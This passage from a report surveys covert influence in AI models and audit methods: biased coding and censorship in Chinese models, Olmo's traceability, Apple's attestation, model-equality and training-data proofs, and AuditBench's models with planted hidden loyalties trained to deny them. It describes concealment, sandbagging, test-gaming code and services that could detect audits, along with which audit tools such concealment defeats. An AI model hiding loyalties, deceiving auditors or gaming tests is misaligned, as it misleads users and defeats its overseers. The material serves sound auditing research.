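Even if the effect is real, it does not show that anyone wanted R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, although VentureBeat wrote that the company was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on one narrow subject changes behaviour on others. Political training may have taught R1 to associate Falun Gong with something bad, and that association may have affected the code it wrote. Running the same test on the base model would help to show whether the effect came from the later training. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as training examples that pair these groups with faulty code, or an instruction to create such examples.

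R1's refusals are better evidence of political training. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail, sometimes noting that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group", before saying that it could not help.

According to CBS News, the consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that, in a similar study, Qwen's code had 130 percent more vulnerabilities when the prompt said the project was for the US government. This result is harder to assess because, without the baseline, the increase could be from a very low rate or a high one.

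### Retraining as a remedy

Several companies and researchers have tried to remove the restrictions permanently. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes one method that trains R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and another that edits the weights most closely linked to censorship. Both reportedly reduced refusals while keeping most of the model's other abilities. The first method is more useful as a repair than as a test, because the training may have taught the model the answers.

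Hirundo, an Israeli startup, edited the weights of Qwen to make what it calls a "Westernized" version. It told CBS that the original model gave censored, biased or propagandistic answers to sensitive political prompts 89.8 percent of the time, and that the edited version did so 2.8 percent of the time. The company tested Qwen with 500 prompts on 15 topics and said the edited model kept its abilities in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

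Hirundo produced these figures for a product it sells. If it scored the edited model on the same prompts it used to guide the editing, the 2.8 percent would be too optimistic. A stronger test would use new questions written by someone else, in several languages, including some on topics Hirundo had not worked on. It should also check for bias in the other direction, since Hirundo's stated aim was to realign the model "to Western standards", which is not the same as making it neutral.

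Outside tests of other retrained models show that the restrictions can survive retraining. Ozerov tested several modified versions of Qwen and found that some leaned less towards China, but that the original slant could still reappear. Casademunt and colleagues cite work by Rager and colleagues, who developed an automated search for censored topics and found party-aligned refusals even in "decensored" models. An automated search can find topics that the writer of a fixed list of questions didn't think of.

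Restrictions can also spread to new models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on output from DeepSeek V4 Flash to test whether the new model would also avoid political subjects. Realtid reports that this avoidance could carry over, but not always fully. Casademunt and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on R1's answers produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, while CrowdStrike found that its coding biases were often more extreme than R1's.

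### Tests of American models

American models can also repeat state-approved content. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues found that text from China's state-controlled media had entered training data and affected answers. According to Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China’s media* (2026), the researchers trained Llama 2, which had seen little or no such material, on just 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

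The weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not public, so the researchers could not repeat this experiment on them. Instead, they asked each model the same political questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 percent of the time for Claude Opus, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet. Ozerov found the same tendency in newer American models, but with a much smaller gap between languages than in Chinese models.

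These answers favour a state without any sign that an American developer chose to favour it, so they do not meet the first condition of covert influence. The Chinese government chose what its media would say, but the study does not show that it was trying to influence American AI. The effect on the user may be much the same as if the influence were deliberate.

In a report by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, researchers in Australia asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. The ten included DeepSeek, but American models showed the pattern too. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and wrote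 in one refusal that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Five requests per leader is a small sample, but all-or-nothing results are unlikely to be chance.

Researchers have run fewer tests of whether American models favour American interests. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* included 100 questions on sensitive topics in US politics and found no significant differences between the models, including both copies of R1. But the comparison group was mostly Western. If all the models in it shared an American slant, and R1 had learned that slant from the same English text, the method would not have detected it.

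### The testers' interests

CAISI tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the agency to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI asked American models the same questions, which makes its comparison fairer, but it asked only about the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Its main finding agrees with those of academic researchers, so it is probably not just a product of the agency's mission.

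CAISI's more recent reports do not update that finding. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when discussing Estonia's security, according to the think tank CEPA. In one example from Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, and added that China had always supported peace and dialogue. An intelligence service is likely to choose questions where it expects to find a problem, so its examples are weak evidence of how common such answers are.

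CrowdStrike sells security products, Hirundo promotes its editing method, and Booz Allen's report called for a ban on the Chinese models it tested. One of Casademunt's co-authors works at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers. Pan and Xu declare that they own shares in American technology companies.

Open weights make these interests less of a problem, because a sceptic can download the same model and repeat the test if the testers publish their methods. Casademunt and colleagues released their prompts, code and transcripts, and Pan and Xu published their questions and data. CrowdStrike published the phrases it added to the prompts, with most company names removed, but not the 50 programming tasks.

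## Olmo and Private Cloud Compute: full disclosure and proof of what is running

Testers of the Chinese models could download the weights but seldom the training data, so they could show a slant more easily than they could explain where it came from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes both for its Olmo models, along with the code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can look for the cause of a behaviour as well as measure it. But even a complete release doesn't let users of an online service check which model is answering them. Apple addressed that problem when it designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

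### What Ai2 releases

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 published these materials with them:

- the text for every stage of training, including a main dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words)
- the larger pools from which it drew that text, with 9 trillion tokens for the main stage
- the code for preparing the data, training the models and testing them
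- the training logs
- the final weights and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training

A reader can compare the pools with the final dataset to see which documents Ai2 left out and which it repeated. However, Ai2 had already cleaned the text in the pools, so a reader needs the original sources to see what the cleaning removed.

Checkpoints help testers find when in training a slant appeared. If a matched control shows that one checkpoint treats two politicians alike and a later one doesn't, testers can concentrate on the text the model was trained on between the two.

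Outsiders have confirmed that the main files are available. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the base model's training data and records a permissive licence for Olmo 3.1 Think, an improved 32-billion-parameter version from December 2025. Ai2 released the latest models in this line, five much smaller ones, on 30 November 2026. They come with 1,707 checkpoints, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

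### Tracing an answer to its training text

The announcement of the 2025 models, Ai2's *Olmo 3*, promises "full traceability back to training data". The public tool for this is OLMoTrace, which searches the data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the example of an Olmo answer containing the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool processes such an answer in five steps:

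1. It splits the answer into tokens and, from each starting point, finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. A run can't start or end in the middle of a word or continue into the next sentence. The tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer. An average answer of 458 tokens leaves 23 runs.
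3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording relates to the question and answer.

The user then sees the Space Needle phrase highlighted beside the documents that contain it. For most web documents, the user can also find the address of the original page.

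OLMoTrace measures how distinctive a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, with a lower product meaning a more distinctive run. Five common tokens that each make up 1 percent of all text have a product of 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Three rare tokens with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each have a product of one in a million billion, so the tool ranks the shorter run higher. In development, this worked better than keeping the longest runs.

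The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. The tool looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this list, and one of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match. Searching the 3.2 billion documents used to train an earlier model, Olmo 2 32B, took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

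### Why a match does not prove a cause

OLMoTrace does not test whether the model would have answered differently without a given training document, so it does not show that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. For example, many web pages mention when the Space Needle was built, so the model would probably still have learned the date if Ai2 had deleted the ten that OLMoTrace retrieves.

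The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives another example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion. OLMoTrace finds "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne" as separate matches in the training data. Since the tool keeps the longest match it can find, the data probably doesn't contain the whole sentence. The sentence is true, but a model could join two phrases from different pages into a false sentence, and both halves would still match.

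Text can also influence a model's output without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes tests of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Anyone who planted text to shift a model's values could also reword it, and a search for exact matches might then miss it.

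A better test checks directly whether a tracing method finds causes. *TRAK* (2023) uses a benchmark in which researchers train a model on a set of abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only after that training. A tracing method does well if it finds the abstracts that state those facts. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them to need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

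Researchers have made more progress on preference training, a later and smaller stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had studied the preference data for Olmo 3. Preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced some of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could then alter the data, retrain the model and compare the result with Ai2's official version.

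Goodfire's method also found a change nobody had thought to test for. The training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The example is silly, but a method that can find unanticipated changes is valuable because an auditor looking for covert influence often doesn't know which person or cause a developer might favour. However, Ai2 was promoting its own openness, and nobody had tried to hide these effects. A later section covers dataset monitoring against a deliberately planted loyalty.

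Finding suspicious examples does not always make it possible to remove the behaviour. In an informal Google DeepMind report, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. These two traits came largely from the "teacher", the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving out the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which examples carry the traits.

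This is a problem for disclosure because Olmo's tuning data also includes examples that a model wrote. An auditor could read every example and not notice a preference that that model had passed on.

Sometimes a whole kind of writing in the training data shapes a model's behavior, and reading any single passage would not reveal this. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that text rich in dialogue between people had an outsized influence on Olmo's social reasoning.

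### The cost of reading and retraining

The main Olmo 3 dataset contains about 4.4 trillion words, using a common estimate of three quarters of an English word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 148,000 years to finish it. TikTok's two billion lines of code would take one person 8,000 years under the assumptions used earlier.

The tuning data is much smaller. For Olmo 2 32B it came to 1.6 billion tokens, which 40 people could read in a year at the same speed. It is also a natural place to look for deliberate influence, because developers use tuning to shape how a model answers. For the main dataset, auditors have to rely on samples, searches and other models.

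The most direct way to test whether a suspected text caused a behaviour is to remove the text, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. The cost depends on the stage of training at which the text entered. Ettinger and colleagues price the full run at $2 an hour for each GPU, the type of chip used for training, and the table applies the same price to two later stages.

| What the auditor repeats | GPUs and time | Cost |
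|---|---|---|
| The whole training of Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days | $2.75 million |
| The extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think | 224 GPUs for 21 days | About $226,000 |
| One preference-training job | 64 GPUs for up to 18 hours | Up to about $2,300 |

An outside team can therefore afford to test many suspicions about preference data, but hardly any about the main dataset. The $2.75 million pays for one run of a recipe that Ai2 had already worked out on smaller models. That run allows only one comparison, and a careful test would need several because two training runs can differ by chance even on the same data.

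Such experiments take less compute on small models. Ai2 did the main training of its smallest 2026 model in about a day on a single eight-GPU machine, and trained the largest in about a week on 16 such machines. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, though. Ai2 used the four smaller models to predict the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, but a particular political preference may not change as smoothly with size.

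### Hashes, reproducible builds and public logs

An auditor who has examined an Olmo model thoroughly still can't tell whether a company that claims to use it does. Grok's published prompts have the same weakness, since outsiders can't confirm that xAI's servers use them.

Users who download a file can check that it is the one the auditor examined by comparing its hash with the hash the auditor recorded. A hash is a short number calculated from the whole contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whether the file is a single page or a model of many gigabytes. In the toy news program, changing the weight of a favoured source from 0 to 5 would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

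Auditors often read source code, but computers run the program that a compiler makes from it. A reproducible build lets auditors check that the program matches the source. Developers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as the date and the order of files, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. If several independent groups build the program and their copies all match the hash the company published, the company can't have added anything during its own build. A fault in the tools they all used could still affect every copy.

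There is no cheap equivalent for a trained model. Repeating the training costs millions of dollars even for Olmo, and large runs rarely end with exactly the same weights, because tiny rounding differences build up.

A company can also record the hash of every release in a public, append-only log. The log links each entry mathematically to the earlier ones, so anyone who has kept an older copy can tell if the company changes or deletes an entry. However, the log does not show which release a particular server is running.

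### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Remote attestation provides that last link, by having a server prove to another computer what software it has started. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that its devices will send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". In outline, the process works like this:

1. Apple publishes an image, or complete copy, of each version of the server software that it puts into use, and adds it to a public log.
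2. When a server starts, its hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads.
3. The server signs these hashes with a secret key protected by its hardware.
4. The iPhone checks the signature and compares the hashes with the public log.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.

If Apple changed the software without listing the new version in the log, iPhones would automatically not use the server, so users don't have to understand hashes or check the log themselves.

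A check at startup would be of little use if Apple's staff could change the software an hour later. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious fault, and any way to widen their access by loading extra software. It also requires that an attacker can't single out a particular user's data. Apple wrote these rules to protect privacy, but similar rules in a chatbot service would make it harder to send one journalist's requests to an altered model.

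In October 2024 Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to outside researchers and offered rewards for reporting flaws. Researchers can inspect releases, check that the log is consistent and start a copy of the server software on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple released the source code only for selected components. For the rest, researchers must study the compiled programs, and they can't rebuild the whole image to compare hashes. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls the arrangement "verifiable transparency".

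### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware reported starting software with a particular hash, as long as nobody has broken the hardware or stolen its key. Apple's proof starts from hardware features, according to its announcement (quoted in mjtsai, 2024). Apple designs that hardware, so users still have to trust the company about it.

Attestation reveals nothing about a model's values. A hash looks equally random whether the model is even-handed or favours one politician. If Apple trained a model to recommend its own products, listed the software publicly and installed it on every server, every attestation check would still pass. Detecting that preference would require the tests of behaviour, weights and training data described above.

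Attestation can make the results of those tests apply to the service. If an auditor has tested a listed version, users know they are getting that version, and the company can't secretly replace it after the audit.

This proof covers only the files that the hardware measures. An auditor would need to confirm that these files include the weights, the system prompt and any output filters. Even then, an operator could influence answers through material that the system fetches while running, such as search results, without changing any hash.

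### Testing which model a service runs

Most AI services offer no attestation. If the stated model's weights are public, a tester can still run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Because a model's output is usually partly random, the tester has to collect many answers from each and check whether both sets could come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. It compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two:

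difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose the only possible answers are yes and no, and two answers count as similar only if they are identical. The trusted copy outputs yes half the time, and the service outputs yes 90 percent of the time. Two random answers from the copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one from each match with probability 0.5. The difference between the copy and the service is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.5 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.32. If both output yes equally often, the difference would be zero apart from chance, so the tester calculates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

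For longer answers, Gao and colleagues compared the text position by position. They tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, such as by storing the weights less precisely or training the models further. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5 percent error rate, chance would produce only one or two false alarms, so most of the differences were probably real.

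The test detects a difference but not its cause, so these results don't show that the 11 services were hiding a political preference. Companies often store weights less precisely to save money, and software faults can also change answers.

Passing the test is limited evidence too. The prompts may not include whatever triggers a hidden preference, and a dishonest service could recognise the test and use the correct model only for those questions. The method doesn't work for models with secret weights, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, unless an auditor has access to a trusted copy.

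### Proving which data a model was trained on

Even if a service runs exactly the published weights, the developer may have misdescribed the data used to train them. A company could release a harmless dataset and leave out the few thousand examples that taught the model to favour a principal. A hash of the dataset would not reveal the omission, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the company published it.

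Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call it "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The verifier needs much more than the final model:

- the training data, in the order that the model saw it
- the training code and settings, including the source of any random choices
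- the checkpoints saved along the way
- the final weights

The developer should commit to these records as early as possible, for example by giving the verifier their hashes, so that it can't make up a different training history later. The verifier then picks some segments of the training, repeats each from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the results are close. They don't have to be identical, because rounding can differ between runs.

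Another check takes less compute. Models tend to do unusually well on text they were recently trained on. If the developer claims to have trained on a certain batch of text just before saving a checkpoint, but the checkpoint does not do unusually well on that text, the claim is doubtful.

Spot checks are good at finding large deceptions and poor at finding small ones. If a developer has falsified a share f of the stretches and the verifier repeats n of them at random, then:

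chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose there are 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier repeats ten, which for Olmo would cost roughly $27,500. The chance of catching a falsified stretch is 65 percent if the developer has falsified 100 of them, but only 1 percent if it has falsified one. Influence planted with a small number of examples could easily go undetected, so it makes sense to repeat the short tuning stages in full and use spot checks only for the main run.

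Ai2 already publishes the kinds of records a verifier would need, so in principle anyone could check Olmo this way. A commercial developer would probably share such records only with a reviewer bound to confidentiality. Attestation could reduce what the reviewer has to see if the training machines signed hashes of the data, code and resulting weights. But those signatures would not show what the data contained, so somebody would still have to examine the data.

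### Two formal limits

Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can add behaviour to a program that is absent from the program's source code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under stated assumptions, some hidden model behaviour is undetectable.

Neither result implies that any particular company has hidden something in its products, or that audits are useless. The SABRE bias and Twitter's subscriber boost were ordinary rules that people could find, and an audit that catches such rules is worthwhile even if it would miss a perfectly disguised one. The 2022 proof covers only what examining a model can reveal, so the same influence could still be found in training records, internal messages or an employee's testimony.

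## AuditBench: comparing audit methods on models with planted behaviours

An audit can be useful even if it misses some hidden behaviours, but its value depends on how many it misses. Nobody can measure this with a commercial model alone. If testers find no political loyalty in a chatbot, it may have none, or their method may be too weak to detect it. To test the method, researchers can train a model to have a behaviour they chose, give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and see whether the auditor finds it.

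In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. But people can do such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and success with one model may not carry over to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with planted behaviours and used an AI investigator that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones.

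### The 56 models

All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Several of these would be covert influence if a developer put them into a real product:

- a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy
- scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation
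- a slant in the model's own favour when it summarises information
- purely positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers, and normal feedback for everyone else

Other models flatter the user, invent citations about AI safety, or become increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

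Before any audit, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. An investigator that fails on one of these models has therefore missed a behaviour that was present.

### Tools that change the model's input

An investigator using ordinary questioning can write a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation. Most commercial AI services give programmers roughly the same access.

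Three more tools rely on how a chat model reads a conversation. The model receives it as one continuous text, with special markers where each user or assistant turn begins.

In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer and the model continues it. For example, the investigator might begin an answer about a treaty with "The country that deserves more from this deal is". A model that normally avoids taking sides may then finish the sentence.

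The tool samples the user's turn by ending the prompt with the marker that opens a user's message. The model then writes a question instead of an answer, and that question may resemble those in the conversations it was trained on.

Text completion leaves out the markers altogether, so the model continues plain text and may stop behaving like a guarded assistant. Casademunt and colleagues used the same approach to get suppressed facts out of Qwen3.

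Each of these three tools also comes in a batch version, which Sheshadri and colleagues call "scaffolded". The investigator can give a hint about what to look for, and another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs. The tool runs them all and returns every input with its output.

Automated scenario testing leaves even more of the work to AI models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program in which one AI model tests another across many situations. The testing model develops a short "seed" instruction into a conversation, for example one that gives the other model a chance to deceive its operator. Another model then scores the transcript. For AuditBench, the researchers ran 106 standard seeds three times on each model, with conversations of up to 15 turns. They gave the investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

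### Tools that use the activations

The remaining tools need white-box access. Each layer of Llama produces activations for every token, and each tool turns these numbers into something an investigator can read or use.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers give a feature a label, such as "criticism of governmental systems", by looking at the texts that activate it. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder tool runs the model on 50 general questions, takes the 50 most active features at each token, discards those that concern only grammar or don't form a coherent group, and returns the remaining labels.

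A model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step early, at layer 50, to show which words the model would produce if it stopped there. The tool then keeps the places where this early prediction differs most from the final one. For instance, if an answer begins "Certainly" but the early prediction is "Moscow", the investigator can look into why.

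An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary words. AuditBench's tool queries it with the same question five times at each token because its answers vary.

Steering alters the activations while the model writes. For honesty steering, the researchers ran each model on a pair of texts, one honest and one deceptive, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The tool adds this difference back in:

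steered activations = original activations + strength × (activations on honest text − activations on deceptive text)

AuditBench sets the steering strength at 0.75 because higher values brought out more evidence but made the answers less coherent. The investigator sees the steered answer beside the normal one. A second version uses the difference between answers that begin with a revealing prefill and answers that begin with a bland one.

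### Procedure and overall results

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always ask the audited model ordinary questions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each audited model and configuration, or 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in total.

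| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or text completion, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User's turn in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 35.5 percent is an average of very uneven results. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, so the investigator found them reliably just by talking to the model. It also found the animal welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information that might help someone harm animals, in 60 of 64 audits. In an earlier summary of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that ordinary questioning often failed to bring out the loyalty to Russia. That case is more relevant to covert influence, because a developer who plants a loyalty would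 presumably not want it to appear in every conversation.

Petri's summaries lowered the average but helped with some behaviours. With them, 41 of 64 audits caught a model deferring to mistaken users, up from 17, but only 37 caught the animal welfare behaviour, down from 60. Most of the standard seeds test for dramatic sabotage, which none of the 14 behaviours closely resembles, so this tests those seeds more than Petri itself. Several AuditBench researchers work at Anthropic, which made Petri, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

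The scoring is generous in that an investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate also doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. A real auditor would have to check every finding before publishing it.

These are corrected results. In the first round, a data error led some of the models with stronger concealment to add an invented user message after their own answers. The researchers found this while checking 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviours, then retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The earlier summary's figure of about 37 percent for ordinary questioning predates the correction.

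### The effect of how a behaviour was planted

The success of a tool depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Planting method | Concealment | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Average over all tools 51.3%. Batch text completion 86.6%. White-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for questioning alone |
| Documents | Stronger | Batch text completion 82.6%. White-box tools averaged 3.5 points below questioning alone |
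| Conversations | Weaker | White-box tools and questioning alone both near 34%. Modest gains from batch tools |
| Conversations | Stronger | Average over all tools 22.2%. No tool more than 2.1 points above questioning alone |

Text completion probably works so well on the models trained on documents because it resembles their training task. Their training data included thousands of accounts of PRISM-4's behaviour, and a suitable opening could lead them to produce another. Text completion is therefore useful for catching a developer who planted a loyalty by training on documents. It would help much less against one who trained the model on examples of loyal answers, which seems the more natural way to shape a chatbot.

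On the hardest models, those that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment, nine of the 12 extra tools gave worse results than using none. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of the four kinds of training is most like what auditors will face, and they warn that a benchmark built around only one of them could create false confidence. The tool that scored 58.0 percent overall would have scored much higher or lower with a different mix of models, so that figure is not an estimate of how often a real audit would succeed.

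### Useful evidence that did not help

A tool can return strong evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a model that already knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output pointed towards it. Several tools did better in such tests than when the investigator used them and had to work out the answer for itself.

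One reason was that the investigator often ignored the tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it one input at a time. As a result, the relevant behaviours emerged in only about 15 percent of audits, although the batch version brought them out reliably. When the investigator used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions did better largely because they don't rely on the investigator to think of good inputs or keep trying.

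Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Investigators that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as investigators that hadn't. Half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which investigators without Petri almost never raised.

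The investigator sometimes had correct evidence but failed to recognise what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic, but the investigator reported flattery.

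The tools made a large difference when the investigator followed up the right clue. With one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 audits using ordinary questioning, 8 using the sparse autoencoder, 14 using activation oracles, and 15 each using batch prefilling and batch text completion. The sparse autoencoder's feature labels mentioned AI governance, so the investigator questioned the model about several policies and found that it objected to regulation only when the subject was AI. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others while developing the tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work.

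The model that praised Anthropic's researchers is a better illustration of the trigger problem, because it was not used to develop the tools. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the favouritism, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator sampled the user's turn in batches, the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then ran a matched control, comparing the model's answers to users from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

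An audit of a real company therefore needs both access and expertise. A reviewer who has the activations may still miss a slant towards Russian interests if they don't know what those interests are in a particular dispute. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow with more capable investigators. A human expert might also recognise clues that Haiku missed, but AuditBench did not test human experts.

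### Whether an auditor needs the weights

The AuditBench results don't show that auditors can do without the weights, even though the three best tools are black-box tools. That conclusion would support Google's 2021 argument against source code access, and it would suit any developer that wants to keep its model secret.

These tools need more access than an ordinary customer has. Sampling the user's turn and text completion both require control over the markers in the conversation, which the developer of a closed model can easily withhold. An auditor limited to the chat interface would get the investigator's 35.5 percent rather than its 58.0 percent.

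AuditBench also tested the white-box tools narrowly. The investigator could not choose which questions to run through the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or the activation oracle. It received results for the same 50 general prompts each time, and these may reveal little about a preference that appears only in discussions of foreign policy. The investigator also could not retrain the model, although retraining had exposed facts that Qwen3 usually withheld.

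A newer tool that needs the weights did better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nearly 600 models with known behaviours from the same base model, then trained a small add-on that makes models from that base describe their own behaviour when asked. With the add-on attached to AuditBench's models, the investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. These figures predate AuditBench's correction, so the 59 percent is not comparable with the newer 58.0 percent.

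The add-on also makes models report behaviours they don't have. In one test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, two models that did this reported it or something similar in 33.0 percent of answers, but models with other faults also did so in 15.8 percent. AuditBench's scoring hides much of this problem because it does not penalise wrong guesses. The add-on also works best on behaviours added after the base model it was trained on. For two behaviours already present in that base model, the rate of correct reports fell from 22 and 26 percent to 8 and 10 percent. An auditor who has only a company's finished model would face the same limitation.

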